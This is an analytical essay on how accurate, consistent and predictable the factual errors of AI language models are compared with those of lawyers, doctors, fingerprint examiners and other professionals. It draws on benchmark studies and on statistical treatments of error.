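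Vals AI reports that the lawyers had fewer zeros than the AI products and more often got partial credit for a correct answer. It attributes this to their shorter, more direct replies. The lawyers may therefore have given wrong answers less often than the products that outscored them. The number of zeros doesn't prove this, because it also includes missing answers. Technical faults left Counsel Stack without a reply to four questions and Midpage without a reply to three.

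Two of the published examples show a failure by the lawyers and a failure by the AI products. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations. The lawyers cited the statute's definition and a single ruling but did not explain the exceptions, and they scored 18%. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80% to 100%. The other question was about remedies in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised the vocabulary of securities sales and scored 100%. The AI products mistook it for a real estate question, cited the wrong provisions, or both, and scored 3% to 80%.

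The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of individual questions, by an average of 31 points, and trailed by an average of 9 points where the lawyers won. Together, these margins imply an average lead of about 21 points. That is inconsistent with the overall scores, which put the products 5 to 9 points ahead and are safer to rely on.

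The selection of products may have made AI look better than it is, because vendors could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The lawyers all came from one firm, and nobody could ask follow-up questions, which lawyers often use to find out what a client needs to know.

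Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, from 2024, reports that specialised legal tools hallucinated on at least one query in six, and that general chatbots in an earlier study hallucinated on 58% to 82% of queries. These are hallucination rates for older systems, so they can't be compared directly with the later accuracy scores to measure progress.

### Which comparisons hold up

| Work | AI systems and date | Closeness of the match | Who did better |
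|---|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity defaults, mid-2025 | Poor: different tasks, judges and thresholds | No ranking possible |
| Health questions prone to misinformation | Five chatbots, February 2025 | None: no doctors took part | No ranking possible |
| Emergency diagnosis from records | o1, a model series from 2024 | Close, but only two physicians | The model, mainly at triage |
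| Advice on specialist cases | GPT-5.4 and other leading models, spring 2026 | Same cases, but generalist physicians | The models, on a score that rewards completeness |
| Legal research | ChatGPT (model not named) and three legal tools, July 2025 | Close, but vendors could withdraw | The AI tools on marks, the lawyers on avoiding zeros |

When models and professionals work from the same written material, the models now usually produce the better answer overall. The physicians and lawyers in these tests had no trouble with the format, and scorers in the Boston study could rarely tell AI answers from human ones. The tests used o1 and the July 2025 version of ChatGPT, which are both old, so repeating them with current models would probably favour AI more.

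The evidence in favor of professionals is more limited. In law, they received fewer scores of zero and did better on questions that depended on unstated context. In practice, doctors can also examine patients and lawyers can question clients, which none of these tests allowed.

None of the direct comparisons shows whether models or professionals make more factual errors. Each marks whole answers, and an answer with no false claims can still lose marks for leaving something out. There is good reason to ask a model for a full list of things to consider, but these marks don't show whether a model or a professional is the safer choice for checking whether a particular sentence is true.

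## Whether the same question gets the same answer

An adviser who gets 30% of questions wrong might give the same wrong answers to the same questions every time, or might have a 30% chance of getting any question wrong. These two kinds of adviser would score about the same on a test that asks each question once, so telling them apart requires repeating the questions.

### Systematic and variable error

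Systematic error is the part of an adviser's error that recurs each time someone asks the same question. Variable error is the part that changes from one asking to the next. Statisticians call them bias and variance, and with a suitable measure of error they add up exactly:

error = bias² + variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) applies this formula to language models. In an invented example, two models each answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" 100 times, choosing from Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Each answer is represented by four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen city and a 0 for the others. The right answer, Canberra, is (1, 0, 0, 0), and Sydney is (0, 1, 0, 0).

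- The error of an answer is the sum of the squared differences between its four numbers and those of the right answer, which is 0 for "Canberra" and 2 for any other city.
- Bias² is the same sum, calculated for the average of all 100 answers.
- Variance is the average squared distance between the single answers and their average.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Sydney 100 times | Canberra 70 times, each other city 10 times |
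| Average answer | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Average error | 2 | 0.6 |
| Bias² | 2 | 0.12 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.48 |
| Share of error due to variance | 0% | 80% |

Model Y still has a little systematic error, because the average of its answers falls short of the right one. Model X looks far worse here because the example uses a question it gets wrong. Suppose X gives a fixed wrong answer to each of 30 questions out of 100 and always gets the other 70 right, while Y answers all 100 as it does in the table. Both models are then wrong 30% of the time and have a total error of 60, but all of X's error is systematic, while 80% of Y's is variable.

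An adviser can also give a different wrong answer every time, like the chatbot that gave three false dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. If a model picked at random among the 364 wrong dates, its bias² and variance would both be about 1, so half of its error would be variable. Asking again would reveal that something was wrong but would never produce the right date.

Whether the adviser is X or Y matters a great deal when many people ask the same question, but makes no difference to someone who asks one question once. If 1,000 people ask X one of the 30 questions it gets wrong, all of them get the same false answer, and comparing answers only reassures them. If they ask Y, about 300 get a false answer, and their disagreement with the other 700 reveals that there is a problem.

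### How much of a model's error is variable

Hägele and colleagues measured the share of error due to variance, which they call error-incoherence, in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. These models date from the first half of 2025 and are now old. Two of the tasks are factual. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, many of which require reasoning as well as recall, and MMLU covers general knowledge. The other tasks include repairing software and answering questions about how the model would behave in risky situations.

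The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different sets of example questions before each question and took three answers for each set. The variance they report therefore includes both the effect of changing the examples and the randomness in how a model picks its words. Someone who asks the same question again in a new chat might see less variation.

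All these models can reason, meaning they write out intermediate steps before they answer. The longer they reasoned, the larger the share of their error that was variable. Models write more steps for hard questions, so this could mean that errors on hard questions vary more. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each GPQA question at their median length. The longer answers had a clearly higher share of variable error, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

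When the researchers raised the models' reasoning settings, however, accuracy improved and the share of variable error fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger reasoning allowance leaves room to backtrack and correct mistakes, but they did not test this explanation. Users therefore have reason to ask again when a model's chain of reasoning is unusually long for a given question, but not just because the reasoning setting is high.

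The effect of model size depended on the difficulty of the question. The researchers gave Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) 5,700 MMLU questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, the variable share of their error also fell with size. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, though the researchers call the trend noisy. Systematic error fell with size at about the same rate on hard questions as on easy ones, but variable error fell more slowly on the hard ones.

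If that trend has continued, the newest models should have fewer fixed wrong answers to hard questions than older ones, and a larger share of their remaining errors should change when the question is asked again. But the largest of these models was small by 2026 standards, and the questions were multiple choice, so only a few wrong answers were possible.

### Easy questions, repeated and reworded

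Newer models still sometimes fail at things they can usually do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, each asked several times. The questions come in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

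The top five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. In every family of related questions, they produced a right answer at least once. But they got every question right on every try in only 80.5% to 92.4% of families. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best.

That gap can include more than variable error. A model with no variable error, which gave the same answers every time, could still fail one of the four variants in 12% of families. It would then score 97% on single tries but 88% on whole families. The questions also make models look less reliable than they are in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five leading models had failed in four tries. Few of the errors concern facts about the world, since 73% of wrong answers came from questions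 about what is in a picture.

Rewording a question is closer to what happens in practice than repeating it, since two people with the same problem rarely type the same sentence. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote ten related versions of each of 541 instructions, such as a request for a blog post of at least 400 words. They counted a model as reliable on an instruction only if it complied with all ten versions. GPT-5 complied with 95.9% of the original instructions, but its score was 18.3% lower, or about 78%, when it had to comply with all ten versions. It was the most reliable of the 46 models, and the worst model's score fell by 61.8%.

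Those falls are partly to be expected, because requiring a model to succeed ten times lowers any score that starts below 100%. If GPT-5 had an independent 4.1% chance of failing each version, it would comply with all ten only 66% of the time. It did better than that, so its failures probably clustered on certain instructions, assuming that the new versions were about as hard as the originals. Some of the new versions also changed the task. "Around 450 words" is a stricter demand than "at least 400 words", so a model that meets one and misses the other hasn't been inconsistent in a way that should worry a reader.

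*Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) reports tests of 60 models on 1,171 questions from professional exams in software testing. Answering these questions is closer to recalling a fact than following an instruction about length is. When the researchers made small changes to the questions, the best models' scores fell. One possible reason is that the original questions were in the models' training text, in which case the lower scores are more accurate.

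### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tried repetition with questions of the kind people actually ask. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked the answers to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. There were five criteria:

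- factuality, which covers accurate claims and a fair account of the evidence
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness, or whether the information is current
- consistency, both over time and between different ways of asking
- civic responsibility, which includes balance and not spreading misinformation

Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. Despite the report's title, Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases. In one, a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

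The more common faults look systematic. Chatbots sometimes presented out-of-date information as current, or missed a change in a policy or a figure. Several also described a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Someone in Scotland who was given the English rule could easily get it again if they asked a second time, and the matching answers would not reveal the error.

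A daily test also detects changes that aren't due to chance, since a company may update its model overnight or a web search may return different pages. Sometimes the answer should change. A chatbot that gave the same benefit rate throughout the ten weeks would be consistent, but its answer would be wrong once the rate went up.

### Professionals who see the same case twice

People's judgements also vary, and the best-known account is *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgements that should be identical, and their formula for error is the one above, with noise in place of variable error. In one of their studies, underwriters at an insurance company set premiums for the same invented customers. The company's executives expected two underwriters to differ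 by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

The variation between underwriters has two parts. Some underwriters are always stricter than others, or always stricter about certain customers. The same underwriter might also have set a different premium on another day, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call occasion noise. They think this is usually the smaller part. However, a premium isn't a factual claim, and there is no answer key to check it against.

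Fingerprint examiners answer a factual question when they decide whether the same finger left two marks. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Bradford Ulery and colleagues retested 72 examiners on 25 pairs of prints that each had judged about seven months earlier. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90% of their decisions that they didn't. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive".

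Examiners in the study had wrongly declared a match in four of the repeated pairs, and none of them made the same error again. They repeated 30% of the errors in which they had ruled out a true match. In the researchers' earlier and larger test, examiners had made that error on 7.5% of true matches. The 30% repeat rate falls between the roughly 7.5% expected if such errors were equally likely on every matching pair and the nearly 100% expected if they came from fixed misreadings. Much of the variation came from borderline pairs, on which the examiners disagreed with each other and with themselves.

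Doctors show a similar pattern. Sara Jackson and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, had 49 American pathologists examine the same 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. Pathologists who diagnosed invasive cancer the first time did so again in 92% of cases, compared with 53% for atypia, a condition between normal tissue and cancer. Agreement between different pathologists was lower, at 89% for invasive cancer and 43% for atypia. These figures measure how often diagnoses changed, not how often they were wrong, although at least one diagnosis must be wrong when two diagnoses of the same slide differ.

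There is therefore a roughly even chance that the same doctor would have diagnosed a patient's atypical biopsy differently on another day, and nobody could tell this from reading the first report.

### Statisticians and repeated runs of one model

*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compares repeated attempts by a model with the work of professionals. The study reused a 2016 competition in which teams of statisticians with doctorates each wrote a program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. The organisers knew the true effects because they had simulated the outcomes. The teams received a description of the datasets but could not see them. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and had it write 20 separate programs.

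Three of the 20 programs did not run. Eight produced errors about as large as those of the middling competition entries, and none matched the best entries. Perrett and colleagues measured error in standard deviations of the outcome, a scale on which an effect of 0.8 counts as large. Five programs had errors ranging from about 3 to more than 200 billion. These errors came from subtle conceptual mistakes, such as weighting the sample incorrectly. The model also changed its approach between attempts, using one family of weighting methods in 11 programs and a machine-learning technique called causal forests in 8.

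The experts' errors varied much less than the model's, even though the comparison seems to put the experts at a disadvantage. Different teams have lasting differences in training and preference, which 20 runs of one model don't have. One statistician repeating the task would presumably vary less than the whole field did.

The comparison also favours the experts in other ways. The organisers assembled nine of the 18 expert entries after the original competition from the methods that had done best, which must have narrowed the spread. A team would also normally fix a crashing program before entering it, so the human entries had probably passed a check that the model's had not. Even so, two expert entries failed. Their 95% intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, averaged about five and six standard deviations in width, which is too wide to be of any use.

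The result can't safely be applied to factual questions, where answers can't be wrong by margins like 200 billion. The model is also several releases old. Still, the study gives a good reason not to judge a model by one successful attempt. Someone who ran Codex once and got one of the eight respectable programs would not have known about the other twelve.

### Whether inconsistency separates models from people

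On this evidence, models and people both answer inconsistently. Both make some errors repeatedly and others only sometimes, and theошибки that vary occur mostly on hard or borderline questions. Perrett and colleagues have shown that a model can vary more than professionals do on one task that involves long chains of decisions. In the fingerprint and biopsy studies, professionals changed their answers often enough to show that inconsistency is not peculiar to models.

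Memory may make the difference between models and human experts look larger than it is. A doctor who hears the same question twice in one appointment will remember the first answer and repeat it, so the repetition is weak evidence of what the doctor would have answered a month earlier. For this reason, Ulery and Jackson waited at least seven months before retesting people. A new chat usually starts without access to the previous one, so a user can see a model's answers vary within a minute.

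A fair comparison would ask professionals and models the same factual questions several times, with long gaps between rounds for the professionals. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) uses part of this design. People and models answered the same comprehension questions three times, and an answer counted as stable if it was right all three times or wrong all three times. Under this definition, an adviser who is always wrong gets a perfect stability score.

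Variable error is also easier to deal with than consistent error. Asking a model again is quick and easy, and a changed answer can be a sign of error, whereas a second biopsy report takes days and usually a second doctor. When a model or a person always gives the same wrong answer, repeating the question doesn't reveal the error, so the person asking needs another way to tell which questions are risky.

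## Whether errors can be predicted from the question

Predictability is how well someone can tell from a question, before seeing the answer, whether an adviser will get it wrong. It depends on who makes the prediction. Ordinary users have only a general sense of which questions are hard. Experts know which questions in their field have settled answers. A computer program can compare a new question with thousands that a model has already answered. Errors that look random to a user can therefore follow a pattern that a program can detect.

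### What ordinary people expect to be hard

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared models' errors with people's expectations of difficulty. They tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023, all now obsolete, from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM. The models worked through five sets of tasks, each in 15 natural phrasings:

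- adding two numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the largest city within a certain distance of another
- answering multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level
- rearranging information, such as shortening the talks in a conference schedule

For each set, the researchers looked for a measure that matched what people expect to be difficult, such as how little known a city is. They converted it to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scored 92.

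People's expectations predicted the models' errors, and accuracy fell as difficulty rose in nearly every case. But models also made errors on the easiest questions, with the one exception of GPT-4, which was nearly perfect on the easier science questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues describe models that could add 50-digit numbers but might fail at "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the user typed "3913 + 92 =".

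The models abstained about as often on hard questions as on easier ones, although they could have avoided errors on the hardest questions by declining to answer. GPT-4 hardly abstained at all. People who checked the answers often missed the errors.

The study provides little evidence about well-known places, because its participants were mostly not experts and found even the question about Toronto hard. It also left out models that search the web or reason at length before answering.

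Later studies have found that people's sense of a question's difficulty still helps predict model errors, but it can mislead in both directions. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly with "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch". In *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people had solved, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that nobody who tried them had solved. Someone who checked only the answers to questions they found hard would miss errors like "torch" and spend much of their time confirming correct answers.

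More reasoning may widen the gap between what models and people find difficult. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a simple predictor to estimate how hard mathematics problems would be for GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, from the model's internal activity just before it began to answer. The correlation between these estimates and difficulty scores based on students' results fell from about 0.65 at the lowest reasoning setting to about 0.45 at the highest. Factual recall may behave differently, since extra reasoning can't supply facts the model never learned.

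### What experts can foresee

Experts can do better than this, at least in their own field. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models and a group of experts to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. All the experiments came from papers published after March 2025, and the models had no web search, so they couldn't look up the results. Each expert answered questions in their own subfield.

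The models got 14% to 26% of the questions right, and the experts got about 20%. Both also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models' ratings were almost useless for predicting errors, because the models were right about 20% of the time whether or not they had called a result predictable.

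Models were also more accurate on questions that experts rated as feasible and less accurate on those that experts rated as difficult. The models' errors were therefore not random, even though the models' own ratings did not predict them.

This is good evidence that a chemist can judge which of a model's predictions about chemistry to trust. It is weaker evidence about ordinary factual questions, because nobody knew the results of these experiments until someone ran them. The experts also rated each question while trying to answer it, which takes far more work than glancing at it before asking a chatbot. The safest group can have contained at most a fifth of the experts' answers, if they were right 80% of the time there, at least 5% of the time elsewhere and 20% of the time overall.

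An AI assistant may fail a question even when someone who has studied the question rates it easy. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports a test of AI assistants on the European Union's AI Act. On the 34 questions that an annotator had rated easy, the assistants failed 13% of the time by the looser of two standards and 17% by the stricter.

### What a program can predict

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step program that predicts a model's success on each question separately.

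1. GPT-4o rates each question on 18 scales, which run from 0 to 5 or more. They cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the question is.
2. The model under study answers a large number of these questions. The researchers used 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests and 15 models, the most accurate of which was OpenAI's o1.
3. The program learns which ratings go with right and wrong answers. It then estimates the model's chance of success on questions it hasn't seen.

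Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with theirs. The program uses one more feature, how hard the answer is to guess.

The researchers scored the predictions with AUROC. This is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one the model got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program 1.

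The program averaged 0.84 on new questions from tasks it had seen, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar tests. In the paper's preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) add that the drop on unfamiliar tests was mostly in the scores for reasoning models, which fell by 0.05 to 0.11.

Part of this success may come from telling easy tests from hard ones. GPT-4o got 98.9% of questions right on a date arithmetic test and 27.2% on a chemistry test, so even a program that knew only which test a question came from would score well above 0.5. Prediction is probably harder within a single subject. For example, the ratings for social science knowledge separated right answers from wrong ones less well than those on any other scale.

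Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, puts the method's accuracy on new tasks at about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This number probably comes from the two models' AUROC scores of 0.88 and 0.87, but AUROC doesn't measure the share of predictions that were correct. Those scores also come from tasks the program had already seen, and on unfamiliar tasks they were 0.85 and 0.84.

Better models' errors may be harder to predict. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but their predictor's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible predictor reached 0.76 at the high setting, so much of the drop was due to the first predictor's simplicity.

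A person typing a question into a chatbot can't use either method. The method from Lugoloobi and colleagues requires access to the model's internals, and the one from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues requires thousands of the model's past answers. A company that runs a chatbot has both, and could use the methods to warn people about questions the model is likely to get wrong or to send those questions to a better model.

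### Why some facts are riskier than others

Users can still make rough predictions of their own if they know what causes errors.

#### Rare facts

The best-understood cause of errors is the rarity of a fact in the training text. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate from the share of facts that appear there only once.

Suppose a training text contains ten statements about birthdays. Five are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and the other two are each about a different town councillor. The once-seen rate is the share of statements about someone who appears only once, which here is two out of ten, or 20%. Each statement counts separately, so Einstein counts five times in the total.

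The once-seen rate estimates how likely the next question is to be about someone whose birthday isn't in the text. It is based on Alan Turing's idea that if a sample of text keeps turning up new people, there must be many more who aren't in it. The model's errors come mainly from questions about these missing people. It may well remember the two councillors' birthdays, which are used to estimate roughly how often missing people will come up.

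The version of the proof that OpenAI published in 2025 gives the exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- s is the once-seen rate.
- w is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, which is 364 for birthdays.
- N is the number of statements in the training text.
- δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching its training text. It is usually small after the first stage of training.

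With 10 million statements and a once-seen rate of 20%, the second term is about 0.5% and the third about 4.2%. If δ is close to zero, the model must get at least about 15% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. With a billion statements, the third term falls to 0.5% and the bound rises to 19%. With 10,000 statements, the third term is about 90%, so the bound is below zero and any error rate satisfies it.

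The bound assumes that users ask about each person as often as the training text mentions that person. Someone researching their family history asks mostly about people who hardly appear in the training text, so they should expect many more errors.

Users can't see the training text, but they know that people have written more about presidents than about village mayors. An obscure subject is therefore one of the more useful signs that an answer may be wrong. It is an imperfect sign because even a fact about a famous person can appear rarely in writing.

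#### How models read words

Other causes produce errors that users would struggle to foresee. OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, though the correct answer is 1. Models receive words as tokens, in this case something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells out the word first, counts correctly.

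Someone who knows about tokens can predict this weakness, and a change in method can fix it. Without that knowledge, it looks like the kind of bizarre lapse that Schneier and Sanders describe.

#### Recent events, languages and regions

Web search removes much of the risk of asking a model about recent events, but only if it finds the right page. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's news. The questions came from six regional BBC services over two weeks in February 2026. The best chatbot, running on Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right.

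Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the services but only 79.3% for the Hindi one. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Even without GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the six chatbots, the error rate was about 16% for the Hindi service and 5% to 8% for the other services.

The chatbots understood Hindi but had trouble finding the right article. Across all languages, 38.8% of errors occurred because the search found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, the chatbot answered from a page on a related subject that gave different facts. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always gave the correct answer.

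One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The figure in the BBC's Hindi article was 7%, but the chatbot found a figure of 10% to 12% on an English-language industry website and answered 10%. The researchers counted this as an error because their answer key used the BBC's figure. Some of these errors may therefore be disagreements between sources.

The language of a question only partly predicts whether the answer will be wrong. Hindi questions made up a sixth of the total and, by calculation from the published rates, about 29% of the errors, so checking only the Hindi answers would miss most of them. The accuracy gap between Hindi and the other languages could be smaller for users in India, because the researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English-language pages. All the accuracy figures are probably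 too high for ordinary use, because accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options.

#### Questions with a false premise

The Stanford researchers also changed a detail in some questions about the United States and Canada so that each contained a false assumption, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong person. The four leading models they tested had scored 88% to 96% on normal questions. Grok 4 scored 70% on the altered questions, and GPT-5 scored 19%.

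This pattern is strong, but the user can't exploit it, because anyone who knew the premise was false would have asked a different question. A journalist who routinely checks the names and dates in a question before asking it could avoid some of these errors, but someone who is sure of a false memory has no reason to check.

### What kinds of slips people make

Human errors have patterns too, and some resemble the models'. Doctors, for example, miss a far larger share of spinal abscesses than of heart attacks, which are much more common. Schneier and Sanders describe this kind of pattern when they say that people make mistakes at the edge of what they know.

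Newspaper corrections show a different kind of human error. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text and Its Application* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classifies 234 corrections that the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 121 concerned a wrong word, 79 a wrong number, 30 a whole phrase and four a grammatical error.

| Type of error | Example | Corrections |
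|---|---|---|
| Wrong name of a person, place or organisation | Washington State for Oregon | 57 |
| Wrong character with the same sound | two spellings of the surname Honda | 23 |
| Wrong number of digits | 2 tons for 20,000 tons | 15 |
| Wrong unit or period | per barrel for per gallon | 11 |

The last three types in the table made up 49 of the 234 corrections, or 21%. Iwamoto and colleagues then looked for these types in 620 hallucinations from two existing collections and found only one case. The models usually replaced a name with another of the same kind, such as one former Japanese prime minister with another, or a number with one of the same length.

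The comparison is rough because the hallucinations were answers to questions, whereas the corrections came from articles. Of the 620 hallucinations, 375 came from a collection in which researchers had deliberately prompted the model to hallucinate. Published corrections are also a poor sample of newspaper errors, since newspapers correct very few of the mistakes their sources find.

Even so, slips like these don't fit the view that human errors come at the edge of knowledge. A reporter who writes "2 tons" for "20,000 tons" probably knows the right figure and has left off the zeros. This can happen in a story on any subject, so an editor can't find such slips by judging how difficult the subject is. But names and numbers accounted for well over half of the corrections, and an editor can check all of them in a story without guessing which are wrong.

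Slips are also easier to notice in the finished text. Iwamoto and colleagues give the example of a record for the heaviest person that states the weight as 635 g instead of 635 kg. Readers can see that this is wrong without knowing the record, but they would be much less likely to notice the name of the wrong prime minister.

### Whether model errors are spread evenly

On the evidence here, models are more likely to make mistakes on some questions than on others, contrary to Schneier and Sanders's claim that mistakes are spread fairly evenly over what models know. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% to 99% between tests, chatbots did worse on Hindi news than on any other, and experts could identify questions on which models were more likely to fail. The bound on rare facts also implies that a model should be far more reliable about what goats eat than about a councillor's birthday.

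Some researchers argue that errors fall into a few recurring types. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) cites a catalogue that sorts the failures of 83 models into 17 categories, and a study in which two types of error accounted for 86% of failures on a programming test. But users can't tell from a short list of types which answers are wrong. For example, one of the two programming errors, AssertionError, usually means only that the program produced the wrong result.

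The claim still holds in a weaker form, which is that users can't foresee enough of the errors to check only the risky answers. In the example of the two advisers, each made 100 errors in 1,000 answers, and their client had time to check 200. The table shows how many errors she would find if a program like the one built by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues chose the 200 answers for her. It assumes that the program's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

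| How the client chooses 200 answers to check | Errors found | Error rate among the other 800 |
|---|---|---|
| At random (Adviser B) | about 20 | about 10% |
| Program with an AUROC of 0.75 (unfamiliar tests) | about 50 | about 6% |
| Program with an AUROC of 0.84 (familiar tasks) | about 64 | about 4.5% |
| By recognising the hard questions (Adviser A) | 90 | 1.25% |

On this calculation, a model falls between the two advisers. Choosing what to check is worthwhile, since it finds two to three times as many errors as checking at random. But a client who needed an error rate of 1% could not get it this way, even with a program trained on thousands of the model's answers. An ordinary user would probably do worse than the program.

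## Whether skill in a field is a sign of reliability

Someone who can't tell which answers are risky may judge the adviser instead. A client who hears a lawyer explain a difficult point of tax law correctly will probably stop worrying about the easy points. This habit combines three inferences, and each needs its own evidence:

- An adviser who gets hard questions right will get easier ones right.
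- An adviser who did well in a professional examination will do sound work.
- An adviser with more experience will make fewer errors.

### From hard questions to easy ones

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had done on a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from school chemistry to logic puzzles.

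For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. When it did, models often didn't behave as people expected. Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a short sum wrong. It tracked the players' positions correctly in one football puzzle but not in an almost identical one.

In a small comparison using chemistry questions and logic puzzles, participants who saw one answer from a person predicted that person's other answers better than they predicted a model's. Their predictions about people were more accurate when they were more confident, but this relationship was less clear for models. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, so the comparison gives modest support for inferring how someone will answer other questions from one answer, even when that someone is a person.

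The study is best known for finding that stronger models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences. Let b be someone's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer a question correctly. The score for that question is b if the model is right and α(1 − b) if it is wrong, so a larger α puts more weight on errors. An α of 1 represents a user who relies on the model when at least 50% confident, and an α of 99 represents one who requires 99% confidence. Of eight models, GPT-4 had the highest score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). Alpaca, a far weaker model, had the highest score at the 99% threshold (0.392).

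The gap at 99% is small, and it doesn't show that a cautious person would be safer with Alpaca. At that setting of α, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would trust the model's wrong answers. Calculated from the published scores, that trust was about 63% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. Vafa and colleagues divide each model's score by its highest possible score, so GPT-4 gets no credit for making fewer errors. They also used a program's estimates of people's beliefs and only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the difference could be chance.

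Their theoretical argument is stronger. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may then trust it with easy ones and get wrong answers, while a user of the first model would never have asked it to do calculus.

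Later work supports the idea that people judge models by human standards. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people expected the same things to be difficult for models as for people. It also describes a study in which access to GPT-4 made management consultants perform worse on a task that the model was bad at. Professional training therefore doesn't necessarily protect against this mistake.

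All eight models that Vafa and colleagues tested are obsolete. The best current models rarely fail elementary questions, so success on a hard question is now more often followed by success on an easy one. But if a model gets 97% of easy questions right, someone who stops checking its answers to those questions will still accept three wrong answers in every hundred.

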